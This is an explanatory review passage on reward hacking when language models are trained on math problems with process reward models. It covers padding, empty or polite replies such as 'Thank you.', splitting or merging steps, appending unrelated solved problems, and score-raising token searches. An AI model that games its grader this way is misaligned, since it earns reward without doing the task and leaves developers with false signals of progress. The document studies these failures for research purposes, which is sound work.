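Researchers had encountered the same problem 25 years earlier with a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal. A reward only for arriving would have come too rarely to learn from, so they added a reward for riding towards the goal, with no penalty for riding away. The program ended up circling the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning the added reward on the half of each lap that headed towards the goal.

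Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a toy example in which each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. One move forward and one move back together earn $(-1+3) + (-1) = +1$, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough scores higher than one that reaches the goal. A filler step with a score of 0.12 works in the same way, since it adds a little to the total and the model can repeat it at will. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that repeated bonuses for single steps can favour long runs and late endings in any task that is supposed to finish.

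The standard cure is potential-based shaping, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Klassen's toy version, the potential rises by 3 with each place closer to the goal, so moving forward still earns 3, but moving back now loses 3. A move forward and a move back cost 2 points in total, exactly as they did before anyone added a bonus.

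Ng and colleagues proved that rewards of this form never change which policies are optimal. As in Delta, the terms cancel: with $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of zero at the end, the extra rewards along any route from $s$ to the end add up to $-\Phi(s)$. That sum depends only on where the agent already is, so it can't change how the agent's choices rank. Badly chosen potentials may slow learning, but they can't reward the agent for going in circles. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that can't be written as a difference of potentials will lead the agent to a worse policy in some tasks.

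Delta resembles this scheme, but it subtracts the next step's score instead of the previous one's. If the PRM's score served as the potential, step $k$ would receive $p_k - p_{k-1}$, whereas Delta gives it $p_k - p_{k+1}$. With true shaping, the extra reward from step $k$ onwards comes to $-p_{k-1}$ after cancellation, which was settled before the model began writing step $k$. With Delta, it comes to $p_k$, the score of the step that the model is choosing. Ng's guarantee therefore doesn't cover Delta, and the model still has an incentive to write a step that the PRM overrates.

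This also makes Delta useful, since a reward that left every preference unchanged would add no information about which steps are sound. Each step gets credit for its own score and for the final answer, but not for the scores of later steps. Uesato and colleagues got a similar effect by treating every step as a separate episode. The formula still leaves a slight incentive to keep writing, because a step earns its own score only if another step follows it. In the experiments, that incentive was worth at most 1 point, compared with 5 for a right answer, and training with Delta stayed stable.

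*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original theory. Its potential is the share of short continuations from a given point that reach the right answer, so a filler passage that leaves the odds unchanged earns nothing. This requires an answer key for every problem. *SHAPE* deliberately departs from the theory in one respect, because the theory protects long-winded solutions as well as short ones. Its discount factor falls from 1 towards 0.9 as a passage gets longer, so a longer passage must improve the odds by more to earn a reward. Three models trained with *SHAPE* scored 2.6 to 3.8 points higher across five math benchmarks than with outcome rewards alone, and wrote 23% to 32% fewer tokens. The length penalty has to stay small. When the discount factor could fall to 0.7, the models cut their reasoning short to avoid the penalty, and performance collapsed.

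The same paper describes a way to game a bonus that resembles a difference of potentials but isn't one. An earlier method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), gives each passage of a successful solution a bonus equal to the final result minus the potential at that point. The bonus is largest where the odds of success were lowest, so a model could increase its reward by getting into difficulty and then recovering. As evidence, Ai and colleagues cite how often passages lowered the odds during training, a rate that jumped late in the MRT run and declined steadily in their own. This fits the explanation, but a fluctuating rate is weak evidence of a strategy.

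### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues had a different reason for using the minimum. They noticed that people who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often rank each one by its lowest step score, whereas training on the same PRM adds the scores up. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as its return, and later steps receive nothing, on the grounds that they had no part in the mistake.

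The implementation is a small change to the rewards. Each step's score is multiplied by a weight that grows as the score falls:

$$p_k^{*} = \frac{e^{-p_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-p_j/T}}\; p_k$$

With $T = 0.1$, the value they used, a step gets about 150 times the weight of one that scores half a point higher. The weighted scores then add up to roughly the lowest step score, so the rest of the training code can still add up scores as before.

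Their grader was good by the usual tests. They trained it on PRM800K's human labels, and it scored 57.5 at finding errors on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the Qwen team's PRM trained on the same labels. It also gave negative scores to steps it judged wrong, so a nonsense step would normally lower the total score instead of raising it slightly.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum still led to a collapse in performance at step 25. By step 80, the average over five math benchmarks had dropped to around 30, compared with 39.5 before training. A run that also rewarded right answers on a tenth of the problems collapsed at the same step.

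One response from training shows how the sum favored preparation over calculation. Asked to rotate a complex number about a point, the model wrote three steps of preparation and then six of calculation, some of which were wrong. Under the sum, each step's credit is its own score plus all later scores. The three preparatory steps received 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six calculating steps received negative values, including some the PRM had marked as correct. The update therefore made preparation more likely and calculation less likely. Under the minimum (in a softened version, with $T = 1$), all nine values were negative, and the lowest was at the first wrong step. This is much closer to what a wrong solution would receive from a check of its final answer.

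After enough updates of the first kind, the model describes how to solve a problem without solving it. One model was asked for the value of a trigonometric sum that equals exactly 12. It wrote seven steps with headings, which recommended rewriting the terms with trigonometric identities, converting cotangents to tangents and exploring multiple-angle formulas. The last step advised adding the results "to arrive at the final numerical value", but the response never gave that value. The response contained no false statements, so a grader that looks for errors had little to penalize. Pan and colleagues describe this as a structural bias of the sum, in which a few high-scoring steps make up for the wrong ones.

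Using the minimum step score removes that trade, because adding good steps can't raise the lowest score. Training the same model this way stayed stable for over 200 steps, and the model averaged 49.3 on the five benchmarks, slightly better than the 48.3 it reached with answer checks alone. With the PRM, it also needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems.

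### One long step, or none

The minimum did not end the hacking, though. Cheng and colleagues ran into two further exploits, and both involve writing fewer steps.

In one case, the model wrote its whole solution as a single block. The cause was the baseline, the group average that the algorithm subtracts from each response's reward. An early version subtracted the average step reward once for every step, so a ten-step solution lost ten times as much as a one-step solution. The software split responses into steps at blank lines, and the model stopped writing blank lines. In one example, it worked out the median of a triangle with sides of 34, 34 and 32 in one block, misplaced a corner of the triangle and answered $\sqrt{545}$, about 23.3, instead of 30. The PRM could give only one score to the entire argument, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. The researchers fixed this by computing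 the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum length of a response instead of its actual length.

The other exploit was harder to get rid of. At step 270 of the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the PRM's rewards climbed while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to answer math problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Every run that relied only on the PRM ended this way.

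Empty answers can get high scores partly because the PRM scores each step using only the problem and the text so far. A polite opening phrase contains no mathematical error, and a real solution might follow it, so the PRM gives it a high score. That score doesn't change if the response ends there.

When a response's score is the minimum of its step scores, adding a step can lower the score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Unless something else rewards the final answer, the model therefore has nothing to gain from writing more steps. Suppose correct steps score 0.9, wrong steps score 0.1, and the model gets each step right nine times out of ten. A ten-step solution then has only about a 35% chance of containing no wrong step, and its expected minimum is about 0.38. If "Thank you." scores 0.8, the model scores higher on average by writing that instead of a solution. It would have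 to get nearly 99% of its steps right before a ten-step solution scored higher.

When the model can't solve a problem, an honest attempt is almost certain to contain a bad step, so an empty answer easily scores higher. The four rules differ in how they treat this case. For example, an attempt that goes wrong halfway might have step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, while a bare "Thank you." scores 0.8, and neither contains the right answer.

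| Rule | Attempt that goes wrong halfway | "Thank you." |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.7 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The sum gives the attempt the higher reward, but only because it rewards length. Clip and the minimum give a higher reward to an answer that says nothing than to an honest attempt that fails. Jiaxuan Gao's runs with Clip avoided this outcome, probably because every training problem had an answer check worth 5 points, which a model that says nothing can't earn. PURE's runs without answer checks lacked this safeguard. Delta also gives the attempt the higher reward in this example, but that reward depends entirely on the first step's score. An attempt that began with "Thank you." and continued from there would get almost as high a reward.

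Cheng and colleagues overstate the problem when they call this kind of hacking inevitable whenever the PRM is the only source of reward. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a PRM built without step labels succeeded using PURE's own code, including its use of the minimum step score. This PRM learned from a language model's estimates of where the first error lies, and a 1.5-billion-parameter math model trained on its scores finished about 4 points ahead of the same model trained on answer checks. With a conventional PRM, training collapsed within 50 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 270 in Cheng's runs, but lasted several hundred steps on the smaller model.

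The two PRMs were almost equally good at picking one of eight finished solutions, with their choices averaging 60.0% and 60.1% correct over three benchmarks. People usually rely on this test, but it would not have shown that one PRM would fail within 50 steps and the other wouldn't. The researchers investigated why the second PRM was more robust, but they have not fully explained it.

### Checking answers on a tenth of the problems

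PURE's remedy for empty replies was a small amount of ground truth. The training set held about 8,000 problems, and for about 800 of them, chosen at random, a right final answer earned an extra point. The PRM alone supplied the reward for the rest. Cheng and colleagues tested three starting models and reported average accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | Answer checks only | PRM only | PRM, plus answers for a tenth |
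|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The combination did best with every model, even though the runs in the "answer checks only" column had ten times as many answers to learn from. Its training curves for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were also about as stable as those with answer checks alone.

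The best-known gain, from 49.3 to 53.3, is less reliable than it looks because nearly all of it comes from one benchmark, AMC23. Accuracy there rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, a difference of nine problems out of 40. On the other four benchmarks, the average rose by only 0.6 points. The other two models gained less overall, 2 and 3 points, but their gains do not depend on AMC23 in this way.

The figures also come from the best version of each model saved during training. For the PRM-only runs, that version was saved before the empty replies took over. Identifying it would require correct answers to check against, so a method that uses no ground truth in its rewards may still need some to decide when to stop training.

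Checking a tenth of the problems isn't always enough, as the conventional PRM runs in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* showed. On the other nine tenths, an empty reply still gets the same reward as before. The share that needs checking presumably depends on how badly the PRM overrates empty text and on how many of the checked problems the model can solve. If the model can't solve a checked problem, the check never adds to its reward.

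Checking answers against the ground truth can also fail to prevent padding, as Cheng and colleagues found in a run on Qwen2.5-7B with the PRM's rewards doubled. For 360 training steps, some of the wrong responses were long and repetitive, but none of the correct ones were. At step 361, a few long, repetitive responses contained an answer the checker accepted. They received the full reward for the answer, and the PRM did not penalize them because its training data contained nothing similar. Using the minimum step score doesn't prevent this, because repeating an acceptable step leaves the lowest score unchanged.

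By step 365, rewards and accuracy had collapsed. Each step was a single update on 512 responses, so the model had trained without trouble on more than 180,000 responses before about 2,500 more ruined it. The researchers then tried counting highly repetitive responses as wrong, using a measure based on identical stretches of text. This made little difference because the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the measure could not detect.

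## Graders that reward the look of good reasoning

A better rule for combining step scores can't help if steps get high scores for the wrong reasons. A PRM learns from examples in which sound reasoning appears with other features, such as textbook phrasing and numbers that match from one line to the next, and any of these features could raise a score. To find out which do, researchers edit solutions and record how the score changes, or train a model to earn high scores and look at what it learns to write.

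### Edits that keep or break the logic

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did both in *Reward Under Attack*. For the editing test, they built a benchmark called PRM-BiasBench by having GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench, the error-finding benchmark, in eight ways. Four edits change only the language. The other four remove or alter the question, or insert an unjustified assumption into the solution. In the pencil problem, such an edit might change the 6 boxes in the question to 8 while the solution still starts from 72 pencils. GPT-4o also checked that each edit worked as intended, and the researchers read the cases where a score moved by more than 0.5.

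They tested two graders with 7 billion parameters each. The Qwen grader learned to find the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. The Skywork grader estimates the chance of eventual success, so they used its score for the last step. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the average changes were:

| Edit | Logic | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Kept | −0.01 | −0.02 |
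| Made wordier | Kept | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | Kept | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | Kept | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Paired with another question | Broken | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | Broken | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unjustified assumption inserted | Broken | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | Broken | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of wording hardly affected either PRM, but their responses to broken logic differed. An inserted assumption lowered a solution's score by 0.78 with the Qwen grader and only 0.15 with the Skywork grader. General reward models are more affected by wording. *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, found that five good ones still had biases related to length and overconfidence.

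Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". Their averages support this better for Skywork than for Qwen, which lowered its score by 0.85 when a number in the question was changed. A grader that responded only to fluency would not have done that.

Some of the paper's other statements don't fit these averages. Tiwari and colleagues write that the Skywork grader reliably penalizes solutions paired with the wrong question, with the distribution of score changes peaking at a drop of about 0.8, and that the Qwen grader mostly fails to penalize them. But the Qwen grader's average drop was larger. The Skywork changes had a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of the solutions could have lost 0.8 or more. They also write in a caption that the Qwen grader misses inserted assumptions. If every score had either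 stayed the same or fallen from 1 to 0, an average drop of 0.78 would mean that the grader missed about 22% of them.

The average drops also depend on the starting scores. The Qwen grader's scores fell by 0.85 on average, so the unedited solutions must have averaged at least 0.85. The Skywork grader may have started lower, leaving less room for a drop. Its small response to inserted assumptions may also reflect its training, since it estimates the chance of a right answer. In the paper's example, the edited step assumes that two numbers are greater than 20 and then carries on as before. If no later step uses the assumption, the chance of a right answer stays about the same.

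PRMs do respond to changes of form larger than rewording. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions after adding steps that restate earlier ones, reordering whole steps, or inserting words such as "clearly". Restatements raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions. Reordering raised scores by that much in 32.8% of solutions for the *Math-Shepherd* PRM and 30.2% for a Skywork PRM. Confident wording had the smallest effect on four of the five PRMs. The fifth hardly responded to any of the changes, and its scores were almost unrelated to correctness to begin with.

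So sounding confident does little to raise these graders' scores, and each grader has its own weak point. The figure for restatements also depends on how the step scores are combined. Shihab and colleagues analyzed graders that average them, whereas Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score for Qwen, which restatements can't raise.

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2026) examined the Qwen grader's internal activity using sparse autoencoders, which separate it into many distinct patterns called features. Of the reasoning features analysed, 80% responded to formatting, such as whitespace and punctuation, rather than mathematical content. This suggests that the grader may reward formatting, but a count of features doesn't measure how much each one affects the score.

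### Does the grader need the question?

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that reward models mostly compare the question with the solution, without following the mathematics. The Salesforce researchers removed the question, swapped it for another, changed its numbers, or cut parts of the solution. Removing the question changed the scores least. Changing the numbers had a much larger effect, especially on grade-school problems. A grader can detect a changed number just by comparing the question with the solution.

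They also tested whether graders could still pick right answers from several attempts. In the first row below, a Skywork PRM with 1.5 billion parameters chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter math model. In the other rows, two graders from the RLHFlow project chose among 8 solutions from a small Llama model. The figures are average percent accuracy on four math benchmarks.

| Grader | Single attempt | Chosen with the question | Without it | With a wrong question |
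|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| RLHFlow outcome model | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| RLHFlow PRM | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The Skywork process reward model selected solutions almost as well without the question. Xu and colleagues also call the loss minor for the RLHFlow graders, but the RLHFlow outcome model's gain over a single attempt fell from 10.4 points to 7.4. They conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem.

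Part of this has a more innocent explanation. Solutions usually restate the facts they use, so a grader can recover much of the question from the first few steps. The candidate solutions also all answer the same question, so seeing it may do little to help the grader tell good ones from bad.

The results with a wrong question are even evidence in the graders' favour. A perfect grader would reject every candidate because none answers the question the grader was given, so its choice would be no better than chance. The RLHFlow graders came close to that level. The experiments show that these graders rely heavily on consistency, including consistency with the question when there is one, but they don't directly test whether a grader follows how one step leads to another.

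A harder test would use solutions that are wrong but internally consistent. The pencil solution with 37 in place of 27 is one example. Everything after the subtraction follows from it, so only a grader that checks the subtraction can find the mistake. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, create training data of this kind. They insert an error into a verified chain of symbolic reasoning, recompute all the later steps from it, and confirm that the wrong step doesn't follow from the ones before. Training on this data made PRMs better at choosing among eight answers to logic problems, with early signs of a benefit in mathematics. This improvement doesn't measure how often existing graders accept coherent but wrong solutions.

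### Why wrong steps get through

Counting the wrong steps a PRM accepts gives more direct evidence. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Qwen grader accepted 95% of the correct steps in the PRMBench benchmark but caught only 31% of the wrong ones. Another PRM, ReasonEval-7B, caught 21%. The Qwen figure looks surprisingly low next to the large drops in PRM-BiasBench, but a changed number in that benchmark openly contradicts the question, while a wrong step in PRMBench can look just like a right one.

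Agrawal and colleagues trace the problem partly to the training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of full solutions are, because a solution that goes wrong usually contains several good steps before its first mistake. A PRM that labeled every step correct would match the labels on 73% of steps. The standard loss treats each step separately, so a PRM that can't distinguish whether a step is right minimizes its loss by giving that step a fairly high score.

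To counter this, they retrained the Qwen grader on pairs of possible next steps, one right and one wrong, after the same beginning. Many of the wrong ones were later steps from the same solution, moved earlier to a point where they didn't yet follow. Such a step may be true and well written, so the grader has to check whether it follows from the steps before it. The share of wrong steps the grader accepted fell from 69% to 47%, while the share of correct steps it rejected rose from about 5% to 13%. When the researchers used the same kind of extra data but kept the standard loss, the grader still accepted 67% of wrong steps, so comparing steps seems to matter more than the extra data.

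Accepting wrong work does the most harm when right answers are rare. Let $p$ be the share of a model's responses that are right and $\alpha$ the share of wrong responses that a grader accepts. If the grader accepts every right response, the share of accepted responses that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

Agrawal and colleagues show that this is also the limit for best-of-$N$ selection with a grader that only accepts or rejects. Beyond a certain point, more attempts don't help, because the grader can't distinguish the right responses it accepts from the wrong ones. By contrast, a grader that rejects some right answers but never accepts a wrong one only slows the search.

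Suppose a grader accepts every correct response and 30% of wrong ones. If the model solves half of the problems, 77% of the accepted responses are correct, but if it solves only 3%, about 9% are. On problems the model rarely solves, even a decent grader accepts mostly wrong responses, and training reinforces whatever those responses have in common.

### Two training runs

Tiwari and colleagues used problems of this kind in their training experiments. Before those experiments, they searched for text that would raise scores and found 100 tokens that raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork grader's average score for flawed solutions from 0.305 to 0.924, on problems not used in the search. The same tokens raised the larger Skywork grader's average score only from 0.320 to 0.377 and slightly lowered the Qwen grader's.

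They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, on AIME 2024 problems, with the grader's score as the only reward. They did one run with the small Skywork grader and one with the Qwen grader.

With the Skywork grader, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8. This grader's score estimates the chance of success, so an average of 0.8 should mean that about 80% of solutions are right. Accuracy stayed near zero, however, and peaked at 3 to 4%. The model had learned to write elaborate mathematical arguments that were wrong.

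With the Qwen grader, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The model answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence earned reward in much the same way as the empty answers Cheng and colleagues found. Because the responses to each problem were identical, every advantage was zero, and training on the scores could no longer change this behavior.

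The same model learned to write long arguments for one grader and a single empty sentence for the other. Only the first case fits the description of rewarding fluency. The stock sentence is also fluent, but it scores well because it contains nothing the grader can mark as wrong. In their conclusion, Tiwari and colleagues combine rewards above 0.9 with an estimate that 43% of the gain was stylistic, but the rewards come from the Qwen run and the estimate comes from the Skywork run.

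### How much of the gain was style

To get that estimate, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the Skywork-trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which the model had not trained on, and scored them again. Rewording keeps the mathematics the same but should remove any learned phrases that the grader overrates. The score should therefore fall if the model had earned its reward through those phrases rather than through better mathematics.

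| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by $0.641 - 0.246 = 0.395$. Rewording removed $0.641 - 0.472 = 0.169$ of that gain, or 43%. The other 0.226 remained.

The result is surprising because rewording ordinary solutions in PRM-BiasBench had lowered scores by only 0.02 with the larger Skywork grader. The difference may partly come from the graders' sizes, since the smaller one was also much easier to fool in the search for score-raising text. But we would also expect it if training had led the model to unusual phrasing that the grader overrates. Tiwari and colleagues therefore recommend trial training runs before anyone relies on a grader.

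The 43% is a rough estimate because the researchers compared the reworded solutions with the untrained model's solutions in their original wording. Rewording may lower any solution's score a little, so a fair comparison would reword both sets. If rewording also lowered the untrained model's scores by 0.02, the share due to style would be 38%.

A more serious problem is that the 57% of the gain that survived rewording, which Tiwari and colleagues call the content component, isn't necessarily better reasoning. Rewording keeps the equations, the order of the argument and any needless calculations, so a model that had learned to add impressive but irrelevant algebra would keep the reward for it. Accuracy on the training problems had barely changed, so a large improvement in reasoning is unlikely, though some solutions may have got further than before and still ended in a wrong answer. Someone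 would have to check the steps themselves to tell such progress from irrelevant algebra. The test gives good evidence that the model gained reward through its choice of words, but it can't show that the rest of the gain was legitimate.

### A weak model on hard problems

The model in these runs could solve almost none of its training problems, so it had little chance of improving honestly. Grading errors do the most damage in this situation. In a separate experiment, Agrawal and colleagues trained another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the original Qwen grader and with their retrained one. On grade-school problems, it reached 31.2% with the original grader and 42.5% with the retrained one. It scored 0% on AIME problems both times, so AIME accuracy isn't a useful way to compare graders for a model this small.

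The runs therefore show what can happen in a near-worst case. They don't establish that the same graders would ruin a stronger model, or even this model on easier problems.

A stronger model training on easier problems can collapse too. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve many of its training problems, yet it collapsed within 50 steps when trained on the conventional PRM's scores. When trained with the PRM built without step labels, it reached 82.9% on a test set of high-school competition problems, compared with 80.1% after training on answer checks. Since only the grader differed, the model's ability can't explain the collapse.

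The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B hacked both PRMs. With the conventional one, its responses were empty or nearly empty after about 30 updates, while with the other it began stopping after one correct step after about 100 updates. When it was asked for a coefficient of a parabola through two given points, its reply said only that it would start by using those points, and scored 0.98. Similar openings scored between 0.94 and 0.99. They are more relevant than the stock sentence about solving the problem step by step, but they don't solve it either.

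To find the cause of the difference, the researchers trained a third PRM by the conventional method, but with labels from the second PRM instead of humans. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on this grader's scores, it didn't produce the empty responses, but learned to write its entire solution as one long step. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the training method in determining which kind of text a model learns to exploit. This agrees with Agrawal and colleagues' emphasis on the labels, although the experiment doesn't show that the high proportion of "correct" labels is the reason.

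## Language-model judges that write out a verdict

Some process reward models gave almost full marks to a sentence announcing that a solution was about to begin. Those graders output only a number, without first writing out any reasoning. Generative graders are language models that grade in writing. They comment on the steps of a solution and end with a verdict that software can read.

### From a number to a written check

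Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, built one of the first trained graders of this kind. The grader reads the problem $x$, the solution $y$ and the question $I$, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". In the simplest version, the score is the probability that the next word is "Yes". In the fuller version, the grader first writes a check $v$ of the solution. A single check may contain mistakes of its own, so the grader writes $K$ of them (usually 32) and averages the results:

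$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p\left(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v^{(i)}, I\right)$$

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the same two stages for graders of single steps, "think" and then "judge".

One example shows why researchers expected such a grader to be harder to fool. In a math word problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix for $10 a month, plus two other services that cost $10 each, with 20% off for the pair. The proposed solution uses $10 as the price of both services together, discounts it to $8 and concludes that Tim saves $42. A conventional grader gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative grader calculated that the pair costs $16 and answered "No", for an average score of 0.0015.

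A grader that outputs only a number can be swayed by how much a solution resembles correct ones. A grader that writes out a check produces a second answer to compare with the solution's, and if one is $16 and the other $8, "No" is the likely next word. Averaging several checks removes some of the random errors, but not an error that most of the checks share. The advantage was smaller on harder material. For a competition problem, a grader that wrote out its checks and was trained only on grade-school problems gave a solution with an algebra mistake a score of 0.438, compared with 0.827 from the number-only grader.

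When a 9-billion-parameter generative grader chose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. This test again used the scores only to select solutions, not to train a model.

### Labels by majority vote

*ScalePRM*, by Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, used generative graders to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and trained them without an answer key. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 math problems. A 32-billion-parameter model then checked every solution 16 times, explaining and marking each step. The majority mark became the step's label. The researchers picked one written check that agreed with the majority on every step and trained the grader on it, so that it could learn the explanations as well as the marks.

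The majority labels matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 hand-marked steps, compared with 76% for labels from a single check. As with averaging, voting doesn't remove a mistake that most of the checks share, and the new grader learns it.

Giving the checking model the right answer produced slightly worse graders. Rahman and colleagues think the answer distracted the model from the steps, so it passed flawed steps when the final answer was right and failed sound ones when the final answer was wrong. On ProcessBench, the error-finding test, a grader that only marked the steps scored 67.5 with majority labels and 66.4 with labels made using the answers. A grader that also wrote explanations scored 65.7 and 63.2, respectively.

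The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which first learned from examples to put each step between tags. Let $y$ now be 1 if the grader's final verdict is "Yes" and 0 if it is "No", and suppose the grader marks $k$ of a solution's $n$ steps as correct. The researchers tried four rewards:

- **Verdict only.** The reward is $y$. The step marks matter only through their influence on the verdict that follows them.
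- **Verdict and step share.** The reward is $0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$.
- **Selective advantage.** The algorithm computes an advantage from the verdict, then sets it to zero on steps whose mark disagrees with it. A step keeps a positive advantage only if the grader marked it correct, and a negative one only if the grader marked it incorrect.
- **Global step reward.** Each step earns $+1/n$ or $-1/n$. The algorithm standardizes these rewards over all steps of all 16 solutions to a problem and credits each step with its own value plus all later ones. This makes up 20% of the final advantage, and the verdict makes up the rest.

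### Appending, splitting and merging

At first, responses could take any form, and the policy learned to append a different problem that it could solve. One task asked how many minutes a woman's walk takes, including a stop for coffee. The policy worked out a walking speed, answered 2.5 instead of the correct 204, and then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½, twice. The grader gave this response the full reward of 1. With both graders that marked steps, the training reward reached 1 within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on MATH and AIME problems fell to nearly zero. With a grader trained to give only a verdict, a similar collapse came after about 400 updates.

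The appended mathematics was correct, so checking it turned up no errors. The grader's mistake was evaluating a problem that nobody had asked about. Rahman and colleagues fixed this with a simple program that gives no reward unless a response contains exactly one answer section and one boxed answer, with nothing after the answer.

Splitting appeared when the share of correct steps counted towards the reward. Take the pencil solution that subtracts 45 from 72 and gets 37. Its first two steps are correct, the last two are wrong, and the verdict is "No", so it earns

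$$0.4 \times \tfrac{2}{4} + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.2.$$

If the model adds sixteen trivial correct steps, such as "There are 6 boxes", 18 of the 20 steps are correct and the reward rises to $0.4 \times \frac{18}{20} = 0.36$, even though the final answer is still 12 bags.

When scores are summed, padding can raise the reward without limit, but here a failed solution gets at most 0.4 and a passing one gets at least 0.6. The incentive to pad is strongest on problems where every attempt fails, because the verdicts are then all the same and the share of correct steps decides the whole update. In one example from training, the policy solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps after 80 updates and in 39 steps after 270. Both answers were right, but the later solution took nine steps to convert two numbers that the earlier one had converted in two steps. Of the four rewards, this one gave the lowest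 accuracy.

Selective advantage also led to splitting, even though it doesn't reward the share of correct steps. As solutions got longer, the grader had trouble following them and marked few steps as incorrect. Under the formula, only steps marked incorrect keep their negative advantage in a failed solution, so a failed solution is then barely penalized, while a passing solution is rewarded on nearly every step.

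The global step reward had the opposite effect, and the policy put whole solutions into a single step. Suppose a group has two fully correct solutions, one written as a single step and one as four. The single step earns 1 and each of the four earns 0.25. The mean over the five steps is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the standardized values are +2 for the single step and −0.5 for each of the others. Each step's value is then added to those of the steps after it, so the four steps receive −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5. Training therefore favours the single-step solution, although both are equally good. PURE's early baseline had a similar effect. Rahman and colleagues added step penalties to stop both this merging and the splitting under selective advantage.

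### Better than training on the right answers

The simplest reward, based only on the verdict, worked well once the format rules were in place. The table gives average accuracy over six math benchmarks, first for a single attempt at each problem and then averaged over 16 sampled attempts, which is less noisy.

| Reward in training | Single attempt | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% | 34.6% |
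| Right final answers | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Grader that marks steps | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| Grader that explains and marks steps | 47.4% | 45.2% |

The model trained with a grader that explained its verdicts scored higher than the model rewarded for correct answers on all six benchmarks, by either measure. Training with a grader that gave no explanations worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. Rewards assigned by coin flip did not change accuracy, so this model would not have improved with just any reward.

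The written explanations therefore account for most of the gain. Rahman and colleagues say the explanations provide richer feedback, but under this reward the policy receives only a 0 or a 1, so they can help only by improving the verdicts. One could not have predicted this from ProcessBench, where the explaining grader scored lower.

Two other choices probably kept the training stable. The reward depended only on the verdict, so the policy gained nothing by changing the number of steps unless that changed the verdict. The votes also took place before training began, so the policy couldn't influence them. In a separate run, the researchers rewarded the policy directly for agreeing with the most common answer among its own 16 attempts. That run did about as well as one rewarded by answer checks for about 150 updates, then collapsed because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer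 every time.

It is less clear why a grader without the answers should work better than an answer check. The grader may reject solutions that reach the right answer by luck, which an answer check would reward. It is also twice the size of the policy and learned from an even larger model, so the policy may have benefited indirectly from the knowledge of both. The experiment covers only one policy and only mathematics.

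### Full marks for "Thought process:"

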